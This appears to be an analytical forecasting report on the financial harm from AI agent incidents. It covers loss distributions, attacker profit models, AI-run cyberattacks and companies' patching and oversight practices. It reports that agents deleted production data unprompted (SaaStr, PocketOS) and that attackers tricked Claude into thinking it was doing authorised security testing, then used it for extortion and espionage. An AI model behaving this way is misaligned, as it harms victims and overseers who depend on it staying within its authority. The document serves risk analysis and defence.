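Cyber losses are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few very large losses make up much of the total. Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025) uses losses that became public, while Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* uses about 38,000 US insurance claims. *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events* (2022) covers 2008 to 2020.

| Source | Typical loss | Average | Extreme losses |
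|---|---|---|---|
| Cyentia Institute, 2015–2024 | Median $603,000 | $14 million | 5% above $32 million |
| Verizon, 2019–2025 | Median $83,000 | At least $1 million | 2.5% above $5 million |
| *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events* | 85% under $2 million | Not given | 1.4% above $100 million, 0.17% above $1 billion |

Cyentia's median is seven times Verizon's, probably because Cyentia uses public reports, which rarely include small losses, while Verizon uses insurance claims, many of them from small firms. Both sets of figures understate the harm per incident, because Cyentia's data mostly leaves out indirect costs and insurance claims leave out losses above the policy's limit. Verizon withholds the exact average and says only that it has seven figures.

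Researchers usually describe such losses with one of two curves. In a lognormal distribution, the logarithms of the losses follow a bell curve, so a loss of ten times the median is as likely as a loss of a tenth of it. A number called σ (sigma) sets the spread. About two-thirds of losses fall within a factor of 2.7 of the median if σ is 1, and within a factor of 7.4 if σ is 2. The average depends heavily on it:

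average loss = median loss × e^(σ²/2)

In a power law, the chance of a loss larger than *x* is proportional to *x*^(−*b*), so each tenfold increase in *x* divides that chance by 10^*b*. In a lognormal distribution, the factor grows as *x* increases, so very large losses are much less likely than under a power law.

The evidence is mixed on whether a lognormal curve or a power law fits better. In the 2008–2020 data, losses above $100 million are 3.6 times rarer than those above $10 million, and losses above $1 billion are another 8.2 times rarer. This steepening suggests a lognormal curve. *Cyber Risk Assessment for Capital Management* (2022) also found that lognormal curves fit three kinds of cyber loss better than the Pareto curve, a common power law. But a lognormal curve drawn through Verizon's median and its top 2.5% gives an average of only about $740,000, so Verizon's largest claims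 must be bigger than that curve predicts.

*Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 150 events between 2020 and 2024 that each hit several insured organisations. The number of victims per event plausibly followed a power law, with events becoming about 5.5 times rarer for each tenfold increase in victims. A lognormal curve fitted slightly better, but not by enough to establish which curve is right.

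A power law this flat has no stable average. If an event ten times as large is only 5.5 times rarer, each step up in size adds more to the expected total than the step before. Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, found much the same pattern in the number of personal identities lost per event, and *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) found tails this heavy for some kinds of financial loss. Real losses have an upper limit, since there are only so many companies to harm, but the average depends on that limit, which nobody has observed. Henderson and colleagues estimate that an event 100 times the size of the MOVEit data theft, the largest in their data, would happen about once every 206 years. That estimate has a standard deviation of 621 years, so it is little help in forecasting a particular year.

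### Two classes with the same median loss

Suppose two classes of failure each cause 100 incidents a year with a median loss of $100,000. Losses in both classes follow lognormal distributions, but one distribution has a wider spread.

| | Narrow class | Wide class |
|---|---|---|
| σ | 1 | 2 |
| One loss in 20 exceeds | $518,000 | $2.7 million |
| Average loss | $165,000 | $739,000 |
| Expected yearly total | $16.5 million | $73.9 million |

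The wide class accounts for half of the incidents but 82% of the expected harm. Incidents in the narrow class would have to be about 4.5 times as frequent to cause as much harm. A σ of 2 is realistic, since Verizon's figures for the median and top 2.5% imply a σ of about 2.1, and Cyentia's imply about 2.4.

The average of 20 incidents from the wide class would be a poor estimate of the class's true average. Half of the class's expected harm comes from losses above $5.5 million, which are about one incident in 44. A sample of 20 has a 63% chance of including no losses that large, and samples without one average about $378,000, roughly half the true average. A single loss of $10 million would add $500,000 to the sample's average. We would need about 620 incidents from the wide class to estimate its average as reliably as we can estimate the narrow class's average from 20. The Agent Incident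 Registry's 81 cases of real harm by generative agents are spread across all classes, and few of them have a dollar figure.

The share of losses from a given cause can also change quickly within one insurer's business. Resilience's *2026 Midyear Cyber Risk Report* (2026) uses claims from the insurer's customers, mostly mid-size and large companies. Attacks on known vulnerabilities caused 25% of these customers' losses in the second half of 2024 but only 7% in the first half of 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive (2026). Better patching could explain some of the fall, but so could the absence of one or two very large claims.

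The nearest category in Cyentia's data to agents' own mistakes combines accidental disclosure with insider misuse, and it is a poor source for an average loss. Its median loss in 2024 was $6,900, and one loss in ten exceeded about $1.6 million. A lognormal curve through those two points gives an average of $58 million, compared with $13 million for ransomware by the same method. The $58 million figure is almost certainly wrong, because the category probably mixes many trivial disclosures that the law requires companies to report with a few serious cases, and no single lognormal curve would describe that mix. The category also contains leaks, whereas the most common damage by agents is deletion.

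### IBM's figures for attacks on AI

In IBM's 2026 survey, the average breach cost $4.99 million. Breaches involving prompt injection cost $5.89 million on average, and those involving model inversion cost $6.07 million. Model inversion means reconstructing a model's private training data from its answers, which doesn't require an agent.

These averages may come from very few cases. About 126 of the surveyed organisations had an AI-related breach. In IBM's 2025 survey, 17% of organisations with such a breach reported prompt injection and 24% reported model inversion. If the shares were the same in 2026, the average for prompt injection comes from about 21 organisations and the average for model inversion from about 30. Even if costs varied only as much as in the narrow class above, an average from 21 cases would have a standard error of about $1.7 million, nearly twice the $0.9 million gap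 between the averages for prompt injection and for breaches overall.

A small difference in the number of US organisations attacked could explain the whole gap. The average US breach cost $11.5 million, according to Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026). If US organisations were 11% of the sample, as in 2025, breaches elsewhere averaged about $4.2 million. A group of 21 organisations would then average $4.9 million with two from the US and $5.9 million with five, even if prompt injection added nothing to the cost.

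The survey method adds further uncertainty. IBM warns that margins of error don't strictly apply to its 2025 survey because the sample wasn't random, and that it estimated some costs by extrapolation, including the value of lost customers. It also excluded very small and very large breaches, keeping only those with 2,960 to 113,620 compromised records. If the 2026 survey did the same, its averages leave out the largest breaches, which may account for most of the harm. IBM's figures are reasonable evidence that a breach involving prompt injection can cost millions of dollars, but they don't show that it costs more than other breaches. IBM also doesn't report the cost of agents' own mistakes, so the two can't be compared.

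### One cause with many victims

Losses are correlated when one cause produces many of them. If an attacker finds a flaw in a popular agent framework, or plants malicious code in it, every organisation that uses the framework may be exposed in the same week. Mistaken deletions are mostly separate events, so the deletion at SaaStr, for example, did not make the one at PocketOS more likely.

When failures are correlated across companies, one class of failure can cause the most harm in most years while another causes the most on average. Suppose 1,000 companies use the same component, and there is a 1% chance each year that an attacker compromises it and costs each of them $100,000. The expected loss is $1 million a year. Mistaken deletions also cost five of these companies $100,000 each every year, or $500,000 in total. Deletions do more harm in 99 years out of 100, but attacks on the shared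 component do twice as much on average. Forecasters who estimate each class's share of one year's harm should therefore state whether they are giving the average or the most likely outcome.

Verizon's insurance data shows how large losses from shared software can be. Its "supply chain" category includes both malicious code and bugs that cause severe outages. These are only 2% of claims, but their median loss is $252,666, and the top 2.5% exceed $100 million each. There are 600 such claims, so the top 2.5% is about 15 claims, totaling at least $1.5 billion. By comparison, the cheaper half of all claims in Verizon's overall distribution, about 12,400 claims, totals at most about $1.03 billion. Each claim covers a single policyholder, and some of the largest reached their policy limits, so the full losses were higher.

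An attack can reach many victims without causing each one a large loss. Coveware's *Why zero day downstream mass data extortion campaigns are losing their bite* (2026) describes campaigns in which criminals used a flaw in one vendor's product to steal data from hundreds of organisations. Most victims refused to negotiate. They would still have had to pay for an investigation, and the median cost of incident response in Verizon's claims is around $25,000. Five hundred losses of that size total $12.5 million, which is less than some single companies lose to ransomware.

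Agents' mistakes could become correlated too. Copies of a model share weaknesses, but a weakness usually causes damage only when an agent runs into a particular situation, such as a database query that comes back empty. This spreads the incidents over time. A faulty update could bunch them together if it reached many users at once, affected a common task and did damage that was hard to reverse.

How long a fault lasts matters as much as how bad it is. If agents make a billion runs a year and one in a million destroys something, there are about 1,000 incidents a year. An update that made such errors 100 times as likely would lead to about 550 incidents in two days, but more than 8,000 in a month. Automatic updates make such a fault more plausible, as do vendor changes to what agents may do without asking for approval.

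CrowdStrike's faulty update shows how costly a shared mistake can be. It caused an estimated $1.7 billion in losses, the most of the four major multi-victim events that Henderson and colleagues examined. For agents, the closest case so far is a set of file deletions by one released model, which the OECD recorded in July 2026. The OECD's entry doesn't establish whether the model was unusually destructive or simply had many users. Correlated mistakes are therefore a reason to allow for a very bad year, but there isn't yet enough evidence to treat them as normal.

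### Harms that money measures poorly

Many victims of AI incidents don't report a financial loss. In IBM's 2025 survey, 31% of organisations that had a security incident involving their authorised AI reported unauthorised access to sensitive data, and the same share reported disrupted operations, but only 23% reported financial loss. Someone whose medical history leaks may suffer badly without the harm appearing in any company's accounts. A physical injury may appear there only as a legal settlement years later, or not at all.

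Harm from lost public services is also easy to undercount. Business interruption makes up 44% of known losses in Verizon's retail claims but only 16% in those from public bodies. One likely reason is that a benefits office has no sales to lose when its systems fail, even though people go without their payments. Private companies' accounts can miss harm to others as well. Chubb's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) describes how the August 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover affected the whole British economy.

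The choice of measure can change which class ranks first, as three incidents described earlier show:

- By money stolen, the worst is the break-in at a trading agent's dashboard, which cost about $106,200. If the attacker got in through a weak login, it counts as an access and configuration failure.
- By number of people affected, it is the takeover of 20,225 Instagram accounts through Meta's support assistant, a software flaw if Meta's explanation is right.
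- By length of interruption, it is the deletion at PocketOS, an unprompted harmful action that took more than two days to repair.

Converting everything to dollars doesn't remove the problem, because someone has to choose the prices. IBM's 2025 figure for a stolen customer record was $160, which would value the Instagram takeovers at $3.2 million, about 30 times the trading theft. But that figure reflects the breach's cost to the company, not to the customer, and IBM warns against applying it to breaches of millions of records. At $160 each, the 3.7 million records exposed at Sears Home Services would come to $592 million, which could outweigh every other agent incident on record even if nobody misused the data.

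Dollars are still the most practical main measure because they have the most data. Forecasts should also include separate counts of people whose private data was exposed, people injured and days of public service lost, so that readers can apply their own weights.

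## How attackers' incentives would change the mix

The estimates so far describe what attackers did at past costs. But most criminals want money, and they will change methods if another one starts to pay better. AI is lowering some of their costs, and the spread of agents is giving them new targets, so last year's mix of attacks could be a poor guide to next year's.

### What makes a method pay

A simple model captures the main effects:

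profit = targets × success rate × value per success − development cost − targets × cost per target

An attacker pays once to develop an attack, for example to build an exploit, and then pays a per-target cost on every attempt. An attempt succeeds only if it brings in money, so breaking into an account that contains nothing saleable is a failure. *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016) states that an attack is profitable only if the average gain over all attempts, including failed ones, exceeds the cost, which includes finding suitable victims and turning access into cash.

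The example below compares two ways of attacking the same population of agents. All the inputs are invented.

| | Hijacking campaign | Buying stolen credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Development cost | $50,000 | $2,000 |
| Cost per target | $0.10 | $9 |
| Success rate | 0.3% | 2% |
| Value per success | $500 | $500 |
| Gain per target, after its cost | $1.40 | $1.00 |

Hijacking earns 40 cents more per target than buying credentials but costs $48,000 more to set up. The two methods are equally profitable at 120,000 exposed agents (48,000 ÷ 0.40), where each nets $118,000, and hijacking is more profitable above that. Hijacking makes a profit from about 36,000 agents, but between 36,000 and 120,000, an attacker with time for only one method would still buy credentials.

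Small changes in the inputs move this threshold a long way. If AI cut the cost of building the campaign to $5,000, hijacking would earn more than buying credentials once there were 7,500 agents. If hijacking succeeded 0.2% of the time, each target would add only 90 cents, and hijacking would never earn more, however many agents there were. If a shortage left only 60,000 credentials for sale, buying them could earn at most $58,000, and hijacking would earn more than that above about 77,000 agents.

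An attacker's incentive depends on how many targets they can reach before defenders react. Herley points out that mass attacks are very visible, so they attract defenders and competitors. Text that could hijack 120,000 agents isn't worth developing if the vendor will block it after the first 20,000.

### Why most possible attacks never happen

This way of thinking came from trying to explain why most ordinary internet users seem to escape harm in any given year despite poor security. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2013) argues that someone who attacks people en masse must profit on average, and a few easy victims don't guarantee that. For example, knowing a dog's name might open an occasional bank account, but finding out the names of a million users' dogs would cost far more than those accounts are worth.

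Identifying the few worthwhile targets can be the hardest part of an attack. Suppose one target in 10,000 is worth attacking, and the attacker needs one attack in 20 to make money. By Herley's calculation, the attacker needs a visible sign that is 500 times more common among worthwhile targets than among the rest. If one target in 100 were worthwhile, a sign five times more common would be enough.

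For agents, this theory predicts that attackers will not use most of the attacks that researchers demonstrate. Hijacking would become common only when the same text works on many agents and a typical success makes money. The small number of recorded hijackings fits that prediction. The theory also implies that criminals will first target agents with obvious access to payments, because an outsider can tell that they are worth the effort.

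*The Work-Averse Cyber Attacker Model*, by Allodi, Massacci and Williams, focuses on the effort of developing new exploits. In the model, an attacker with a working exploit gradually loses victims as people install patches. Developing a new exploit takes a fixed amount of effort, so the attacker keeps using the old one until a new one would reach enough extra machines to justify that effort.

They tested the model on more than two million attack records from over a million computers running Symantec's security software. For more than two years after a first attack, a second attack on the same program and computer was more likely to use the old flaw than a new one. Even among attacks 1,000 days apart, about 20% used the same exploits. Attackers preferred flaws that were easy to exploit and generally used only one per version of a program. However, the model explains only about a tenth of the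 variation in the number of machines attacked.

If the work-averse model holds for agents, attackers will pick a few easy flaws in popular products, keep using them for years and ignore the rest. Attackers exploited at least six flaws in Langflow within about a year and a half, which seems to contradict the model. Allodi and colleagues found one exception to it, Internet Explorer, where attackers could make a second exploit by copying most of the first. Langflow may be similar, because at least one of its flaws took only a single web request to exploit.

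Cheaper exploits would have different effects under the two theories. If development cost has been the main obstacle for attackers, cutting it should lead to many more exploited flaws. But most of the new exploits would go unused if the main obstacle has been finding worthwhile victims and getting paid.

### How AI changes attackers' costs

AI has made some exploits very cheap to develop. *FORGE* (Shaikh, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that reads the public record of a flaw, builds a small test application containing the vulnerable package, and attacks it. The system at least triggered 409 of 603 flaws (67.8%), for $1.50 per flaw tested, or about $2.20 per flaw triggered. At $1.50 per test, testing a thousand new flaws in agent software would cost $1,500.

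Triggering a flaw is the lowest of Shaikh's three levels of success, though, and a criminal usually needs more. The test applications also made each flaw easy to reach, whereas a real product might have it behind a login. And the study left out memory-corruption flaws, which are often harder to exploit. But Shaikh cites an earlier system that attacked the original software and succeeded on 51% of 841 flaws at $2.77 per flaw attempted, or about $5.40 per success, so the low price doesn't depend entirely on artificial targets. Neither price covers finding victims, avoiding detection or selling what the attacker steals.

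FORGE's success rate stayed near 68% whether EPSS rated a flaw as likely or unlikely to be exploited. Attackers have used only about 1.4% of published flaws, so technical difficulty can't be protecting many of the others today. This favours Florêncio and Herley's explanation, unless criminals haven't yet adopted such cheap tools.

Criminals have mostly used AI for familiar techniques. Some users in Verizon's data sought help with 40 or 50 attack techniques, compared with a median of 15. But most of the AI-assisted malware work involved well-known techniques, with a median of 55 existing malware examples that used them. Under 2.5% of the observations involved techniques with one known example or none. The work-averse model would predict this, since these users were getting familiar results with less effort. But Verizon's data ends in late 2025, so it misses the campaigns of 2026.

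Google's more recent figures suggest that development cost did matter for zero-days. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that Google counted 22 exploited zero-days in August 2026, up from 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. This is only one month of data, and a single campaign can use several flaws, but the doubling is still notable. Cheap exploits often fail, though. After two flaws in the programming language PHP were patched on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most did not work, and AI had probably written them.

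This evidence does not fully support either theory. Cheaper exploits would most likely lead attackers to use flaws in popular products sooner and more often, while most flaws in obscure products would still go unused.

### Attacks run by AI agents

Criminals and spies now use agents to carry out attacks as well as prepare them. In August 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a hacker had used its coding agent, Claude Code, in a data-theft and extortion scheme affecting at least 17 organisations, including health-care providers and emergency services. The Japan Times (2025) reports ransom demands of $75,000 to $500,000, and Anthropic (2025) says a few were higher.

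The hacker also had Claude Code tailor the demands to put psychological pressure on victims. The effort this takes used to limit attacks on individual targets. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* argues that attackers who put effort into each victim reach far fewer people than mass attackers do, so they need victims whose value is unusually high and easy to see. If an agent does the work, smaller victims become worth attacking.

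Only some of the intrusions succeeded in the state-sponsored espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025, according to The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025). The profit model is of little use in such cases, because a government that wants secrets doesn't need to sell them.

Attacks became more automated during 2026. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) describes a profit-seeking group that used agents to do this. At about the same time, Google had not yet seen an attack that AI ran from start to finish, according to eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools*. By 16 November, Google believed it had found one. Otto reports that Russian-speaking hackers used a system that developed exploits and launched them with no human involved. Data on their server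 suggested that the targets were French media, entertainment and education websites.

Government agencies and companies reported more cases within weeks:

- Switzerland confirmed its first five attacks using AI agents. Four succeeded, two of them against critical infrastructure, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026).
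- India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, warned of AI-assisted attacks that abused trusted business processes to trigger unauthorised payments, as The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026) relates.
- Microsoft linked an AI tool to a break-in at an internet provider. The intruders accessed subscriber records and compromised three servers within 13 minutes, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026).

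Failed attacks are less likely to be noticed, so four successes out of five doesn't mean that such attacks work 80% of the time. The attacks are not necessarily inventive. In the campaigns that Dekel and Fakterman (2026) tracked in *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, autonomous agents relied on standard tools, much as Verizon's figures would suggest. The campaigns show that AI has reduced the time and labour per target, but they are much weaker evidence about how much money attackers make.

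### Which attacks count as deliberate misuse

These campaigns count as deliberate misuse, a class that needs a strict rule for which individual losses to include, because almost all cybercrime now involves some AI. Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, told The Hacker News that it is safe to assume all attackers use AI in some capacity. OECD's *AI Agents Enable Rapid Credential Theft and Data Extortion in Cyberattacks* (2026) records a trend of criminal activity as a single entry in the OECD's incident monitor, so the monitor's counts can't replace that rule.

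In this forecast, a loss counts as deliberate misuse if an agent, directed by its operator, took a step that the loss depended on, such as entering the victim's system or moving the money. The thefts from 17 organisations meet this test. A loss doesn't count if the AI only gave advice, or wrote text or code that a person then used, as when a criminal writes malware with a chatbot's help and launches it by hand. The label "AI-assisted" could mean either, so the Indian and Microsoft cases count only if an agent carried out part of the attack.

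When an attacker's agent breaks into a victim's agent, the loss could fit two classes. The rule is to classify it by how the victim's agent failed and to record the attacker's use of AI as an enabling condition. For example, an AI-run attack that exploits a flaw in Langflow counts as a software flaw. Without this rule, every kind of attack on agents would gradually shift into the deliberate misuse class as criminals adopted AI, even if the weaknesses they exploited stayed the same.

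An operator may also trick the agent. In the 2025 espionage campaign, the attackers convinced Claude that it was helping a security company test defences, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. This is still deliberate misuse rather than instruction hijacking, because the attackers were operating the agent themselves.

Even under this strict rule, the class could outweigh all the others. If agents carried out the break-in in 1% of the 22,625 breaches in Verizon's latest report, that would be about 226 cases, nearly three times the 81 cases of real harm by generative agents in the Agent Incident Registry. The rule also counts the whole loss from an attack, even if the criminal would otherwise have carried it out by hand. A forecaster should therefore also give the shares of the other five classes separately, so that uncertainty about criminals' tools doesn't dominate the whole forecast.

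### Whether agents are worth attacking

Agents should be more attractive targets than ordinary accounts. One agent may hold credentials for a mailbox, a code repository and a cloud service, so each successful attack is worth more. Many agents also run on the same software and models, so an attack developed once can be used against many targets. And because agents act quickly, an attacker may have the money or data before anyone notices. Hultquist expects criminals to favour attacks that are "faster than we can respond to".

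Access to an account is hard to turn into money, however. Herley explains that banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so thieves need accomplices to pass the money on irreversibly, and each accomplice is useful only once or twice. This is probably why stolen bank logins sold for a tiny fraction of the account balances. Control of an ordinary person's computer was worth even less. In the market Herley describes, criminals paid about $100 to $180 per thousand infected machines, or 10 to 18 cents each.

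Extortion pays better when the victim gives in, but most victims don't pay. In Verizon's data, 69% of ransomware victims did not pay, and the median payment fell from $150,000 to $139,875. Multiplying that median by the 31% who paid gives about $43,000 per victim. The true average is probably higher, because a few payments are likely very large. At $43,000 each, the 17 victims of the 2025 campaign would have paid about $740,000 in total. This total may be too high, because the hacker stole data without locking victims' systems, and Coveware found that most victims of mass data theft refuse to negotiate.

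Extortionists have kept attacking despite smaller payments. In the same report, ransomware's share of breaches rose from 44% to 48%, although Verizon's heavier use of data from ransomware groups may explain some of the increase. Criminals may be making up for the smaller payments by attacking more victims, which AI agents make easier.

Some agents also let thieves avoid the payment problem, because an agent that can send cryptocurrency or approve invoices can pay them directly, and cryptocurrency transfers are normally irreversible. Thieves can instead use a victim's AI services rather than sell data. SecurityBrief US describes an intruder who got into a company's cloud account with an exposed token, switched on AI services and requested more graphics hardware to run AI workloads at the company's expense. This kind of theft needs neither the victim's consent nor a buyer for stolen data. Agents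 that control money or computing power will therefore probably become popular targets well before agents that only read documents.

### Which classes would grow

The table applies the profit model to three possible changes, each with everything else held constant. "Use" means the number of agents and how much work they do.

| Failure class | Exploits become cheaper | Agents spread | Stolen credentials stop working |
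|---|---|---|---|
| Unprompted harmful action | No direct effect | Grows with use | No direct effect |
| Instruction hijacking | Some growth | Can grow faster than use | Grows if the agent can pay or act at once |
| Access and configuration failure | Loses share | Grows with use | Shrinks, except at servers with no login |
| Software flaw | Grows most | Grows mainly in popular products | Grows |
| Supply-chain compromise | Little change | Can grow faster than use | Shrinks where the aim is to steal credentials |
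| Deliberate misuse | Grows | Little direct effect | Depends on the attacker's aim |

Cheaper exploits mainly help attackers who use software flaws, because exploit development is a large part of their costs. Breach data suggested that software flaws account for between a third and just under half of the break-ins caused by either software flaws or access and configuration failures. Zero-days are roughly a quarter of exploited flaws. If their number doubled, as Google's August count suggests, and each led to as many break-ins as any other exploited flaw, break-ins through software flaws would rise by about a quarter, and their share would be about 39% to 51%. If AI doubled break-ins through every kind of software flaw, the share would be 51% to 63%. The smaller shift is easier to defend, because so far attackers have exploited AI-discovered flaws no more often than others.

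If the error rate stays the same, mistakes increase roughly in proportion to the use of agents, but attacks with a high development cost can appear suddenly. In the invented example, an attacker facing 50,000 agents can earn $48,000 from stolen credentials or $20,000 from hijacking. With 500,000 agents, the attacker can earn $498,000 from credentials or $650,000 from hijacking. An attacker who chose whichever paid more would go from no hijackings to 1,500. Real attackers differ in their skills and costs, so the change would be more gradual. A low count of hijackings in past records is therefore weaker evidence about next year if the number of agents is growing fast.

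Supply-chain attacks have a similar advantage, since one malicious component can reach everyone who installs it. But their profits may depend on the market for credentials. The Hacker News describes TeamPCP, a group that tampers with packages in public software repositories, steals credentials, and then sells them or works with extortion groups. If those credentials expired before anyone could use them, both the group and the people who buy stolen logins would lose income.

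The effect on access and configuration failures depends on why credentials lose value. In the example, if only 1.5% of purchased credentials led to money, each would bring in $7.50 on average and cost $9, so attackers would stop buying them. Hijacking would then become the better choice at about 36,000 agents instead of 120,000. But sellers could win buyers back by cutting the price to $6.50, which would restore the original threshold.

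Stolen credentials might also become cheap because there are so many of them. If agents can collect thousands in six hours, prices could fall even while the logins still work. Buyers would benefit, and access and configuration failures would increase. A falling price alone therefore doesn't show that this class of failures will shrink. Forecasters also need to know how often the stolen logins still work.

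## How defenders' habits would change the mix

When defenders get better at preventing one kind of failure, every other kind makes up a larger share of the remaining harm, so one of them can become the leading cause of harm without causing more of it. Forecasters therefore need to estimate which protections companies will apply, how quickly, and which kinds of failure each one reduces.

### The arithmetic of shifting shares

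Suppose three classes of failure cause 50, 30 and 20 incidents a year, with the same average loss per incident, and a new protection cuts the largest class to 10.

| | Incidents before | Incidents after | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A | 50 | 10 | 50% | 17% |
| Class B | 30 | 30 | 30% | 50% |
| Class C | 20 | 20 | 20% | 33% |
| Total | 100 | 60 | 100% | 100% |

Total harm falls by 40%, but class B's share rises from 30% to 50% and it becomes the leader. In general, if a class with share *s* loses a fraction *f* of its harm and nothing else changes, then

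every other share is multiplied by 1 ÷ (1 − *s* × *f*)

In this example, that is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.5 × 0.8), or 1.67. A protection that halved all three classes would leave their shares unchanged, so a protection changes the mix only if it reduces some classes by a larger proportion than others. Attackers who lose one method may also switch to another, and B and C would then grow in number as well as in share.

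### How fast organisations fix known problems

In 2025, organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities, down from 38% the year before, according to Verizon. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* reports that the 26% figure covers 13,000 organisations.

The rate could drop even if companies did as much patching as before, because the median organisation had 50% more of these flaws to fix than a year earlier. If it had 100 flaws the first year and fixed 38%, it would have left 62. With 150 flaws the next year and a rate of 26%, it would have fixed 39 and left 111. Its backlog would have grown by almost 80% even though it did about the same amount of repair work.

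The 43-day median must describe either the flaws that organisations did fix or individual detections, because most listed flaws never got a full fix. The typical listed flaw therefore stays open longer. Agent software may do worse than average, because tools for building agents are similar to development tools, which had the highest share of unfixed systems of any product category in Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026).

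Weak access settings can last even longer than unpatched software. Verizon's figures come from cloud accounts at third parties, such as suppliers. Those companies resolved half of their multifactor authentication problems within a month, but only 23% of the companies fixed all of theirs. They took almost eight months to resolve half of the problems with weak passwords and wrong permissions. That is more than five times the 43 days for patching, although the two figures cover different organisations. If agent owners behave similarly, software flaws will decline faster than access and configuration failures.

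### What the 2026 patching directive requires

On 10 June 2026, CISA ordered US federal civilian agencies to set their patching deadlines by risk. The order, Binding Operational Directive 26-04, replaces one that gave recent flaws on CISA's list a flat two weeks. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* lists the four questions that determine the deadline:

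- Can outsiders reach the vulnerable system?
- Is the flaw on CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Does the attack give total control of the system, or only partial control?

Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) explains how the four answers determine the deadline for a fix. A listed flaw that gives total control needs a fix within three days, and the agency must also check whether intruders have already used it. An unlisted flaw also gets three days if it is exposed, is easy to exploit automatically and gives total control. Most other listed flaws get 14 days, and some lower-risk ones get 60. If all four answers are favourable, the fix can wait for the next major upgrade.

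Agencies must follow these deadlines from 7 December 2026, according to FedRAMP (2026), the programme that certifies cloud services for government use. FedRAMP is imposing matching rules on cloud providers and will revoke the certification of any that don't follow them after 7 March 2027. The directive could therefore speed up patching for some hosted agents that are widely used outside government.

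The plan works only if few flaws are urgent. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* reports that at one large agency, 1% of flaws fell into the three-day group and 60% could wait for an upgrade. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them. Attackers were exploiting the March 2026 flaw in Langflow within 21 hours, so even a three-day deadline would have been too long.

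The deadlines apply to flaws with a CVE number, so they don't cover most missing logins, excessive permissions or mistakes by agents. Wherever the directive works, it will reduce harm from software flaws, so the other classes will make up a larger share of the remaining harm.

### How companies control their agents

Surveys from 2026 suggest that companies are giving agents more authority than they can supervise, but the results depend heavily on how the questions are worded. In the most quoted survey, 70% of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers said they now let AI do things that "would have required human approval a year ago" (Zorz, 2026, *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*). Illumio, which sells tools for dividing networks into isolated parts, sponsored that survey.

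The 70% figure would include a company that used to approve every calendar invitation and has stopped, so it doesn't show that 70% of companies let agents do whatever they like. When the same survey asked about riskier steps, 29% were comfortable letting AI deploy code changes without supervision and 26% were comfortable letting it grant or revoke access, according to Lagonsin (2026), in *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls*. These questions measured what respondents were comfortable with, not what their companies did.

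The word "agent" is just as loosely defined. Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026) asked about systems that act "without human intervention" and gave Microsoft Copilot as an example, although many people use Copilot to draft text that they then read.

The wording of survey questions matters most when they ask about oversight. The next table adds results from a Palo Alto Networks survey of 2,800 security staff and from reports by Rubrik Zero Labs and Netskope (2026). Riley (2026) describes the Palo Alto Networks survey in *Palo Alto Networks report finds organizations struggle to track and secure AI*. All four companies sell security or recovery products.

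| Sponsor | What respondents said they had | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Illumio | Visibility into how AI reaches data and systems | 84% |
| Palo Alto Networks | Ability to reconstruct what an agent did | At most 60% |
| Illumio | Ability to see and audit every action an agent takes | 49% |
| Rubrik | Complete oversight of active agents | 23% |
| Netskope | A view of the full scope of their AI pipeline | 6% |

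Fewer companies claim to have oversight when the question describes a more complete form of it. The 49% figure is the most useful for this forecast because investigators need a full record of actions to identify what triggered an incident.

A company's confidence in its controls is weak evidence that it has them. In a survey of 202 leaders sponsored by Cequence, 94% were confident that their agents did not have more access than they needed, but only 33% gave agents the least access their tasks required. At least 61% of the companies were therefore confident without taking that step. Only 34% checked an agent's authorisation when it tried to act.

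Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) found that only 31% of 445 respondents had formally adopted a policy on agents. Zenity sponsored the survey and helped write the questions. The answers date from late 2025, so practice may have improved since.

### Which protections reduce which classes

Some protections prevent incidents, while others only limit the loss.

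| Protection | Prevents | Limits losses from |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | Some mistakes and access failures | Any misuse of the agent's access |
| Separate agent identities | Some access failures | Stolen credentials |
| Approval of irreversible steps | Mistakes and hijackings | Multi-step attacks through the agent |
| Backups | Nothing | Deletion and corruption, whatever the trigger |
| Vetted components | Supply-chain compromise | Little else |
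| Logging | Little directly | Incidents that would otherwise go on unnoticed |

Software flaws mainly need patching. These measures do little against deliberate misuse, because the criminal controls the agent and can leave them out. Reducing misuse depends on AI developers catching malicious customers and on victims' ordinary defences.

The most quoted figures on narrow permissions come from Teleport (2026), which sells access-control software and interviewed 205 security and infrastructure leaders. The incident rate was 76% at companies that gave their AI too much access and 17% at those that gave it only the access it needed. Unlike IBM's 92%, these figures include a comparison group. If the rates are shares of companies with at least one incident, and incidents are independent and equally likely within each group, the gap in incidents per company is even larger, at about 7.7 to 1.

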